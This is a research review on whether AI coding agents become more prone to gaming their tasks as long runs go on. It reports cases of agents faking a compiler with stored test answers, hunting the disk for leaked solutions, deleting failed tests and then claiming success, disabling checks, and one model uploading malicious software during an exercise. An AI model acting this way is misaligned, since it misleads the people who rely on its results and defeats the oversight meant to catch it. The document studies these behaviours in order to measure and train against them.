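# Drift of trained dispositions against gaming during long AI agent runs

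## Long agent runs, gaming and the training meant to prevent it

AI developers train models not to game their tasks. Gaming means scoring well in ways the task's designer did not intend, such as by rigging the model's own tests or copying a leaked answer. This training has to keep working when a model acts as an agent, running commands and reading the results for hundreds or thousands of steps without human intervention. Failures, feedback and the model's own earlier actions accumulate in the text it reads, and any of them might cause drift, making the model more likely to game late in the run than at the start.

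Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, for the language C. They gave the agents a specification and a set of visible tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, which the agent never saw. Later in the same search, Codex ran the test programs through GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its new "compiler" recognised each test program and emitted code that printed the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

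Codex may have become more willing to write the lookup table after hours of failure, or it may have been just as willing on its first attempt. The searches typically lasted two to four hours, so there was time for such a change. But a separate program ran the agent repeatedly and kept whichever candidate scored best on the visible tests, so it would have picked a fake solution whenever one appeared. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what can change inside an agent as it works.

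### What changes during a run

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. One pass through this loop is a step, and all the steps from the first instruction to the end make up a run. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

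The model's context is the text it can read at a given step. In Codex, the context begins with general instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note on which files the agent may change and the user's request. The model's reasoning, tool calls and tool results follow in order. The opening stays the same size while the rest grows. If the instructions take up 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the context has grown to 200,000, the instructions are 1% of what the model reads.

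The model's weights θ, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a run. At step t, the model samples an action aₜ from a probability distribution p(aₜ | cₜ, θ), where cₜ is the context. The tool returns a result oₜ, and the harness appends both to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ. Between steps, only the change in context alters the distribution. This is especially clear in Codex because its requests are stateless, meaning that the harness sends the full history at every step and the model keeps no private memory of the previous one. Files on the disk also change, and a new shortcut (a single act of gaming) may become available, but these changes can affect the model's actions only once a tool's output adds something about them to the context. Apart from random sampling, then, a model behaves differently at step 1,000 than at step 1 because its context has changed.

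That text cannot grow forever, because every model has a maximum number of tokens per request. He (2026), in *Context engineering*, notes that tool results, reasoning and user messages accumulate until a long run either reaches the limit or costs money for material that no longer helps. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces the context with a summary so that the run can continue. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote the summary in plain language. Bolin explains that the current version uses a service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, to carry over the model's understanding of the conversation. After compaction, an event from step 50 can influence step 1,000 only if it survives in that list or in a file that the agent reads again. Because one item is encrypted, an outside investigator with the full log may be unable to read everything that the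 model carried forward.

An instruction such as "do not special-case the tests" sits in the context, where logs can bury it and compaction can drop it. A trained disposition is stored in the weights, so nothing in a run can delete it, but it may not affect behaviour in every context. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment built to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and it did not test long runs. Still, if one sentence can cut the rate by four fifths in one model and barely change it in another, several hours of accumulated text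 could plausibly raise or lower it too, by an amount that depends on the model.

### Gaming in the models of 2026

Most of the literature calls gaming "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". NIST, the American standards agency, describes it as a training problem in which models converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it to how models are measured. User ratings, benchmark scores and passing tests are all stand-ins for what people want, and a model can do well on them without providing it.

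The definition of gaming is less clear in borderline cases. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests that combine the same features. The fake compiler has a gap of 97 points. A database program in the same study had a gap of 65 points because it passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, yet it contained no trick. The agent had written separate code for each database command, and the pieces did not work together. Failures of this kind far outnumbered deliberate exploits. The distinction matters for a study of drift because one can ask at which step an agent decided to store the answers, but poor architecture does not come from a single step like that.

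The newest broad comparison of how often current models game is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs with gaming was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports tracker figures of 4.1% each for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The highest figure was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test also counts behavior other than rigging scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions an agent that had to free up disk space and deleted a file that another team was still using.

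These levels depend heavily on the test. On a benchmark that peralice helped to run, Fable 5.2 gamed about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, though the two had tied in Gray Swan's scenarios. Fable's average came almost entirely from two environments, and its rate was near zero in most of the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before the agents had seen anyone else's work, 33% gamed.

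Gaming is even more common on harder problems. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, set coding problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, searching the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying storage, then the rest of the disk. These attempts clustered on the hardest problems. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that all five gamed and most would not admit it when asked. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects. The auditing model judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out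 in 63% of the successful runs.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language model grade 8,600 real coding sessions for two related behaviours. Severe overselling, in which the agent misrepresents how complete or sound its work is, appeared in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection. In one such session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was done. Severe weakening of review, such as disabling a check without permission, appeared in 1.9%. In the coding traffic of Transluce, the research organisation behind the study, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Neither behaviour is quite the same as rigging a test, and the rates differ too much between the two collections to treat 2% as a general rate.

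All of these rates are shares of runs, sessions or solved problems. A model that games in 4% of runs would have the same published rate whether it did so at its second step or its four-hundredth.

### How developers train against gaming

Training also causes much gaming. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a shortcut earns the score and nobody notices, the adjustment makes the model more likely to use it again. Gui argues that the attempts to recover answers are a habit of this sort, learned in training environments that did leak the answer.

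Asking a model not to game its task does little to prevent it. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model gamed in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the designer likely intended. Newer models may well obey better, but results like these are one reason developers try to change the model's weights.

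The most direct method adds a detector to the grader. A second model or a set of rules inspects each training attempt, and the developer lowers the score of any attempt it flags. This method penalizes only the gaming that the detector catches. Rogero notes that penalties on particular patterns of activity reduce gaming without eliminating it, and that penalties based on the model's written reasoning can teach the model to disguise its reasoning and keep gaming.

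In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. A rater who sees a polished final message can easily miss a rigged test much earlier in the log. Anthropic tried this kind of training on models that had learned to game and had also become deceptive in other ways. According to Rogero, the training removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

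In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that gaming is allowed. The model still games and still collects the reward, but it learns to game when permitted and does not come to link gaming with misconduct in general. The developer then leaves the permission out of the prompt when the model is in use. The method mainly aims to stop gaming from spreading into deception and sabotage. Rogero rates it above human-feedback training but adds that researchers poorly understand why it works and have found gaps in it. It also depends on the model's ability to tell whether a context grants permission.

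Training on values or reasons uses explanations instead of scores. The developer trains the model on texts and conversations that explain why, for example, a faked test result harms the person who relies on it. Developers hope that the reasons will also apply to cases that no detector or rater anticipated.

In practice, companies combine methods. OpenAI lists changes to GPT-6 Astra ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is progress, but because OpenAI changed so much at once, the comparison does not show how much any single method contributed.

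### Short tests and long runs

Estimating how often agents game their tasks takes many runs, which cost money. Zhao and colleagues designed their benchmark for long tasks, but they stopped each stretch of agent work after ten minutes, or twenty for compilers. Their 2,046 runs took 2,739 hours of computing, or about 80 minutes each, and cost about $39,000. The same number of day-long runs would take about eighteen times as many hours.

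Agents in real use already go well beyond that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes actions that unfold over hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI built a model for such work and, during limited internal use, saw it do unwanted things that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. Earlier models had tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer.

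The second finding, that the model forgets instructions, is closer to drift than the first, that it is more persistent. A model that is more persistent from the first step will get into more trouble over a long run even if it doesn't change along the way. Forgetting instructions is a change within the run, caused by the context. But OpenAI published no rates for it. Instructions are also the part of an agent's guidance that one would expect to fade first, and a disposition in the weights might last longer.

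A developer who measures gaming on short tasks learns how the model behaves when its context is nearly empty. In use, the same model may reach its thousandth step with a context full of failed tests, error messages and its own half-working fixes. The disposition measured in the first steps may not hold at that point, even if the training carries over well to new kinds of task.

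## How drift differs from a constant risk repeated many times

A model whose disposition never changes will still game more times, on average, in a long run than in a short one, because a long run offers more opportunities. Evidence of drift therefore has to show that the model becomes more likely to game at each opportunity as the run continues.

The per-step risk, written h(t), is the probability that a model which has taken no shortcut before step t takes its first one at step t. Statisticians call it the hazard. It is the share of the action distribution p(aₜ | cₜ, θ) that falls on shortcuts, so it can change as the context does. A run of T steps stays clean only if the model gets past every step without a shortcut, which gives

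P(at least one shortcut) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

Even in a model with no drift, h(t) goes up and down because some steps are more tempting than others. For example, an agent has much more to exploit when a test keeps failing than when it is listing the files in a folder. Drift is a change in h(t) when the model faces the same choice and only the earlier history differs.

### The constant-risk baseline

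If the risk of a shortcut is the same number h at every step, the chance of at least one in T steps simplifies to 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h = 0.1%, that chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, over 20 steps and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, over 2,000 steps. The share of runs with gaming rises more than fortyfold even though the model's inclination to game stays the same throughout.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests using a constant failure rate as a baseline from which to measure deviations. On 170 tasks collected by METR, agents' success rates fell with task length roughly as they would if agents had a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the work. Failing a task is different from gaming it, but the same arithmetic applies to a constant risk of either. A constant risk implies a half-life, as in radioactive decay. If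 the risk of taking a shortcut is 0.1% per step, half of all runs are still free of shortcuts after 693 steps. The risk is also memoryless, so an agent that reaches step 693 without a shortcut has an even chance of avoiding one for another 693 steps.

### A risk that jumps after the first shortcut

Now suppose the chance that the model takes a shortcut depends only on whether it has taken one before. The chance is 0.1% per step until the first shortcut and 20% per step afterward.

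The expected number of further shortcuts is 0.2 times the expected number of steps left after the first one. The model arrives at step t with a clean record with probability 0.999^(t−1). Adding these probabilities over all T steps gives the average number of steps up to and including the first shortcut, or up to the end of the run if there is none: (1 − 0.999^T) / 0.001. The remaining steps come after the first shortcut, so

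expected further shortcuts = 0.2 × [T − (1 − 0.999^T) / 0.001].

For T = 20, the term in brackets is 20 − 19.81 = 0.19 steps, and the answer is about 0.04. For T = 2,000, the term is 2,000 − 865 = 1,135 steps, and the answer is about 227.

| | 20 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one shortcut, under either model | 2% | 86% |
| Expected further shortcuts, constant risk of 0.1% | 0.0002 | 1.1 |
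| Expected further shortcuts, risk of 20% after the first | 0.04 | 227 |

The two models have identical figures in the first row at every length because they differ only in what happens after the first shortcut. A benchmark that reports only the share of runs with gaming therefore can't distinguish them. Counting every shortcut helps, but short runs contain few repeats. Under the second model, only about 1.5% of 20-step runs contain a second shortcut, and a test of 100 such runs has a 22% chance of containing no second shortcuts. A tester would find the difference with several thousand short runs, provided that each run continued after the first shortcut. Even then, the test would not detect a risk that starts to climb at step 500.

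### Four things that look like drift

Longer runs may contain more exploits simply because they offer more opportunities. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) linked tasks into chains of up to seven and recorded whether the agent exploited anything along the way. Exploit rates generally rose with chain length, as a constant risk would predict, but jumped at length five. Thaman attributes the jump to the tasks themselves. The agent can check its own results in the first four tasks, while the fifth is the first that the grader scores on data the agent cannot see. Chains of five thus contain a kind of opportunity that shorter chains lack. Dividing the number of exploits by the number of steps would not correct for this, so a test for drift has to compare similar opportunities early and late in a run.

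In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-8B process a ledger for 400 steps, and one of its jobs was to recognise codes it had already seen. The risk of a first mistake at this job rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The rise was partly due to a change in the questions, because codes that recurred after a gap of 150 or 300 steps were harder to recognise, and most or all of them necessarily came late. With gaps of 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it did not get worse on those items. The rise was also partly due to a change in the model's answers, as it wrongly flagged a new code as old once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

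An agent may also game late because it finds the exploit late. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 314 runs with gaming from three agent benchmarks. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success 76% of the way through, although the flaws had been there from the start. A constant risk does not fit these figures, because it would put the median first shortcut halfway through the run if gaming were rare, and earlier if it were common (28% of the way through in the 2,000-step example). But agents need time to explore the files and understand how the task is scored, and they cannot decide whether to exploit a weakness until they know about it. A successful exploit also tends to complete the task, so it comes near the end of the run whatever led to it. A tester can remove the effect of discovery by telling the agent about the weakness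 at the outset, or by starting the count when the agent first sees it.

Loss of competence is harder to separate from drift. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Average scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some runs ended in a "meltdown", in which the agent loops, contradicts its earlier observations or invents tool results. They detected meltdowns by a sudden rise in the disorder of the agent's tool calls over a five-step window, and found them in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. An agent in that state might overwrite a test file or report a success that never happened, and a grader could easily record either as gaming.

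The direction of the errors can help distinguish confusion from drift towards gaming. Confusion should produce mistakes that lower the score as well as mistakes that raise it, whereas gaming is aimed at raising it. If only the errors that raise the score become more common late in a run, confusion is a poor explanation. However, a confused model may find the honest solution harder and deliberately choose the shortcut instead, which would be real drift caused by confusion.

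Differences between runs can make gaming appear to increase with run length even when the rate of gaming stays constant within each run. Agents take longer on hard tasks and game them more often. Thaman built harder versions of the same tasks without adding exploits. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and the gaming rate rose in all 13 models tested. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who pooled the easy and hard runs would find more gaming in the longer ones and might attribute the difference to length rather than difficulty.

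Pooling runs can also hide drift. Suppose that one run in ten has a constant risk of 1% per step and the other nine have a constant risk of 0.01%. The average risk at the first step is 0.11%. By step 500, almost all of the risky runs have taken their first shortcut and dropped out of the count, so the average risk among the runs that are still clean has fallen tenfold, to 0.011%. A fall like this could hide a moderate upward drift within individual runs.

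Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this for curves that plot agents' success against task length. A single curve can be equally consistent with a falling, a constant or a rising risk of failure within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. The curves alone therefore do not establish that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on, as several analysts had concluded from them. Running each task twice helps show how much of the curve comes from differences between tasks, because the two runs will usually succeed or fail together if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty.

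When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, no model's risk clearly fell as a task went on. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested that risk rose. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and it disappears in the newer release when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people. A rising estimate could also mean that longer tasks are harder for an agent per minute of human work. To resolve this, Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths, for example by cutting it off at different points. Studies of gaming face both problems and could use the same design.

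### Why one shortcut predicts more

Runs that contain one shortcut tend to contain others, but this can happen without the first causing the rest, as in the mixed set of runs above. Most runs with a shortcut in their first 100 steps are on the risky tasks, so from then on they game at an average of 0.88% per step. Runs that were clean for the first 100 steps are mostly on the safe tasks, and they game at 0.05% per step. The early shortcut predicts this eighteenfold difference only because shortcuts are more common on the risky tasks.

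Statisticians ran into this problem a century ago. *Accident Proneness* (Haight, 2001) describes accidents among British women who made artillery shells in 1918. If accidents had happened at random and at the same rate for all of them, about 8 women would have had three or more in five weeks, but 26 did. In 1920 Greenwood and Yule explained the excess by giving each woman her own fixed accident rate. In 1941 Irwin proved that the same distribution would result if each accident raised the chance of another, so the counts alone were not enough to tell which explanation was right. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) takes up the same problem in the study of work and unemployment. Heterogeneity means that people differ, and state dependence means that the event itself changes what happens to them next.

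Counts of shortcuts have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues found more than one independent exploit in 80 of their 314 runs, or about a quarter. That result would fit a model that becomes more likely to exploit again after its first exploit, but it would fit equally well if a few tasks were badly protected.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, calling gaming "addictive". The researchers had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games, and hid each answer in a file that the model could find. The models often needed several games to discover the answers, but once a model had read one, it almost always did so again. The rate of reading answers after the first time was much higher than the overall rate. But the overall rate includes the games that a model played before it knew the answers were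 there, so a model with a fixed willingness to read any answer it knows about would produce the same contrast. A fairer comparison would be with a model that knows where the file is and has never opened it.

Resampling can show whether the first shortcut affects later gaming. A researcher restarts a stored run many times from the step just before the shortcut. The model samples its action at random, so some continuations include the shortcut and others do not. Both groups share the same task and earlier history, so these cannot explain a later difference in gaming. However, the shortcut also changes the agent's situation, since an agent that has copied an answer no longer has to work it out. The researcher therefore needs to give both groups the same new opportunity to game later in the run.

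A researcher can also edit the history directly, as Serval did with an ordinary error. In the ledger task, Qwen3-8B kept a running count of records for 8,000 steps without a mistake. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the correct number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The edited answer clearly caused the later errors. But a false count is very different from a rigged test, and experiments on repeated shortcuts have to establish that earlier gaming causes later gaming.

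### Frequency, severity and judgement

Drift in frequency is a change in how often the model takes a shortcut when one is available. A tester could measure it by presenting the same opportunity, with the weakness already pointed out to the model, at step 20 and at step 1,000 of runs on the same task. A higher rate at step 1,000 would mean that something in the history between those steps had changed the model's response. Repeating the test after a neutral history of the same length would then show whether the content of the history mattered or only its length.

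Drift in severity, or escalation, is a move to more serious shortcuts. An agent might hard-code one expected value, later edit a test and finally replace the program that computes the score. To measure escalation, a tester would keep both mild and serious options available throughout and have graders rate the seriousness of each shortcut without knowing when it happened. The tester would compare average ratings rather than the worst ones, because the worst of 200 shortcuts will usually be worse than the worst of two, even if the model picks every one from the same mix.

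A single plan can also look like escalation if it takes several steps. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues traced, flaws that exposed protected information were the first step 69 times and the last step 4 times. Flaws in how the reward was produced, or in how the scoring handled errors, were the first step 5 times and the last step 77 times. An agent that reads a protected file and then forges the score may have intended to do both from the start.

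Drift in judgement is a change in how the model assesses its own conduct. It might call a hard-coded answer cheating at step 10 and a reasonable workaround at step 1,000. A tester can look for this by pausing the run at many points and asking the same question each time. Anthropic did so in its September 2026 assessment of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model was in a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected, and it uploaded malicious software to a public repository. This was an attack on outsiders rather than gaming, but the same method would apply to gaming.

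Researchers paused the record of 1,881 actions at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the upload, around action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and fell to nearly zero after the first compaction, which replaced the old context with a summary. After the second compaction, near action 1,690, it jumped back to about 40%. Because the jump coincided with a compaction, new outside evidence is an unlikely explanation, and the accumulated text had probably been holding the figure down. The levels are less reliable than the changes, because the wording of the question affected the answers. Describing it as a private note raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%.

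Another method is to show the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, which have no history from the run. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result on its own and judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the original model clearly said this at only 1% of its actions. Some of that gap must arise because the fresh copies had to answer the question, while the original was not asked.

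A model's judgement and conduct can also change independently. In one resampling test, just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet connection was real. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

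## Which situations training against gaming covers

Training adjusts a model's weights using the contexts that come up during training, and how the model acts in other contexts depends on how well those adjustments generalise. A disposition against gaming could therefore hold at step 20 and fail at step 1,000 because no training episode ran that long.

### Why late states are rare in training

Each training update changes the probabilities of the model's actions in some context, and also in similar contexts, because the same weights produce the probabilities in all of them. A developer who trains on episodes of at most 50 steps gives the model no examples of what to do at step 800, after dozens of failures.

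Longer episodes only partly fill this gap, because the model finishes easy tasks early and may hit a step limit on hard ones. Developers who train a model to imitate good runs also often discard the failed ones. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained coding agents only on runs whose final code passed all the tests. They also removed runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. This second filter raised their larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real coding problems, from 36.4% to 40.0%. But the filters also remove many of the states that a struggling agent reaches.

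Lauffer and colleagues measured how far agents move away from their training data during a run. They collected 50 runs on ten coding problems from each of two models trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 50 from Claude itself. Another model converted the history at each turn into 4,096 numbers, which the researchers used to compute the distance between the imitators' histories and Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Random subsets of Claude's own runs stayed close to one another, so ordinary variation does not explain the growth. The measurement covers tens of turns rather than thousands, and an imitator's history can differ greatly from Claude's without making the imitator more likely to game.

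The length of the runs an agent is trained on affects some of its dispositions. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that command-line agents trained on short runs gave up too early, while those trained on very long runs kept going when there was nothing useful left to do.

### How errors can compound

In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the run's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose that the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability e in the states that the expert visits, and that each step costs between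 0 and 1. Then over T steps

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + eT².

Until its first error, the learner has acted as the expert would, so it is in a state the expert visits and e applies. The chance of an error within T steps is therefore at most eT. After an error, the learner may be in a state the expert never reaches. The training data does not constrain its actions there, so in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, for at most T steps. Multiplying eT by T gives eT².

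If e is 1 in 100,000, the extra cost is at most 0.004 over 20 steps and at most 40 over 2,000 steps, so a run 100 times as long has a limit 10,000 times as high. If errors did not compound, the expected number of errors over 2,000 steps would be only 0.02.

We can apply this to gaming by treating the expert as an agent that never games and counting each shortcut as a loss of 1. In the worst case, the model games at every step after it first departs from the expert's behaviour. That departure can be a shortcut or an honest mistake, such as breaking the project so badly that no test runs. Either can put the model in a state it wasn't trained on.

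Some tasks do produce quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that works like a model repeating the last symbol, 0 or 1, with a 0.1% chance of a slip each time. After a slip, the model correctly copies the wrong symbol until another slip fixes it. If a tester supplied the correct previous symbol every time, the model would make about 2 mistakes in 2,000 symbols. When the model reads its own output instead, the formula gives about 755 mistakes. The ledger model that kept counting from a number Serval had altered made the same kind of error.

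Still, eT² is a worst-case bound. It assumes that the model may do anything in unfamiliar states, whereas a model that generalises well may behave properly there. It also allows for errors that even the expert could not fix. Ross and colleagues derive a smaller upper bound for cases in which recovery is possible. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If e is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, the extra cost is at most ueT. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. An agent can replace a hard-coded value with working code, but it cannot easily unlearn a leaked answer that remains in its context.

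Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the learner uses one policy throughout and can represent the expert's. When the learner is trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for language models, its shortfall grows at most in proportion to T. The shortfall did not grow at all in tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, where the researchers scaled the reward so that its total did not depend on length. But the analysis assumes that the demonstrations last as long as the runs the learner later faces, which is not true if a developer trains on 50-step episodes and deploys the model for 2,000 steps.

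### Training on states the model reaches itself

Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so training includes the states that its own errors lead to. If training runs are as long as real ones, the error rate e in training reflects what the model does after its first mistake, and the expected number of errors over T steps is eT. The grader still has to detect a shortcut at step 800. It also typically gives one score for the whole run, which provides little information about which steps deserve the credit or blame, as Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*.

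DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gives the learner expert guidance at every step. Ross and colleagues first train the learner on the expert's runs. The learner then performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. Ross and colleagues add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and repeat the cycle. In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions itself so that a weak learner does not spend whole runs in hopeless states. Under the paper's assumptions, a number of rounds roughly proportional to T produces at least one learner with a low error rate in the states it reaches itself, provided that some policy can fit the collected data well.

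Lauffer and colleagues adapted this idea to coding agents. A student model began each task, and a stronger model took over at a random turn up to turn 30. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger model found and fixed it. Training on 961 of these rescued runs and 2,000 runs done entirely by the stronger model raised the student's success rate from 31.2% to 40.0%, while training on 3,000 of the stronger model's runs alone raised it to 36.0%.

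Li and colleagues randomly chose whether the teacher or the student acted on each turn. Their smaller student solved 27.3% of problems, compared with 22.9% after imitation alone. They also measured how much the student's action probabilities differed from the teacher's in states the student reached. Under imitation, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, so further training on the teacher's states made the student slightly worse at imitating the teacher in states it reached itself. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

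Both studies measured skill rather than gaming. To use DAgger against gaming, a developer could stop long runs at late steps, ask a teacher what an honest agent would do next, and train the model on the answers. The teacher would have to remain honest in those states, which is hard to guarantee if it is a model reading the same long record of failures. Keeping only the runs that pass the tests after the teacher steps in would not solve this, because the teacher could pass by rigging the tests.

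### Habits that depend on context

A model may learn a disposition against gaming only for certain kinds of context. Anthropic's preference training may have had this result in an experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. The training fixed the model's behavior in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the training used chat-like prompts, and up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some agentic tests.

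Anthropic found a similar gap in its released Claude 4 models. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), these models misbehaved in agentic dilemmas largely because most of their safety training consisted of chats without tools. When the researchers added tool definitions to some of the chats and made the system prompts more varied, the model improved somewhat faster on tests of agentic misbehaviour, even though none of the training tasks required the tools.

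Dubiński and colleagues deliberately made models misaligned, applied common remedies and checked for remaining misalignment. Training a model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers mixed such code with helpful chats, trained GPT-4o on the mixture and asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each. Fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the code training, a model trained on data with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

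Other remedies left less misalignment. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. They also tested inoculation prompting by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When given the training prompt again later, the model gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own. Similar and opposite prompts had no such effect on the model trained on its own answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so it may leave weaker triggers than the most extreme results suggest. However, training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B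 in the same way, and the study did not include reinforcement learning.

A long run could supply a trigger by accident. Suppose a model was once rewarded for rigging tests in episodes full of failing tests, and later training taught it not to do so in clean, short tasks. A context full of failing tests at step 800 would resemble the episodes in which gaming was rewarded. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this. If such triggers are the problem, only states that resemble the old episodes would weaken the disposition, whereas a simple lack of coverage could let any unusual late state weaken it.

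### Values that carry over

Training can also affect behaviour in situations very different from those it samples. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained the model on different kinds of data and repeated the tests.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
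|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of near-copies with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

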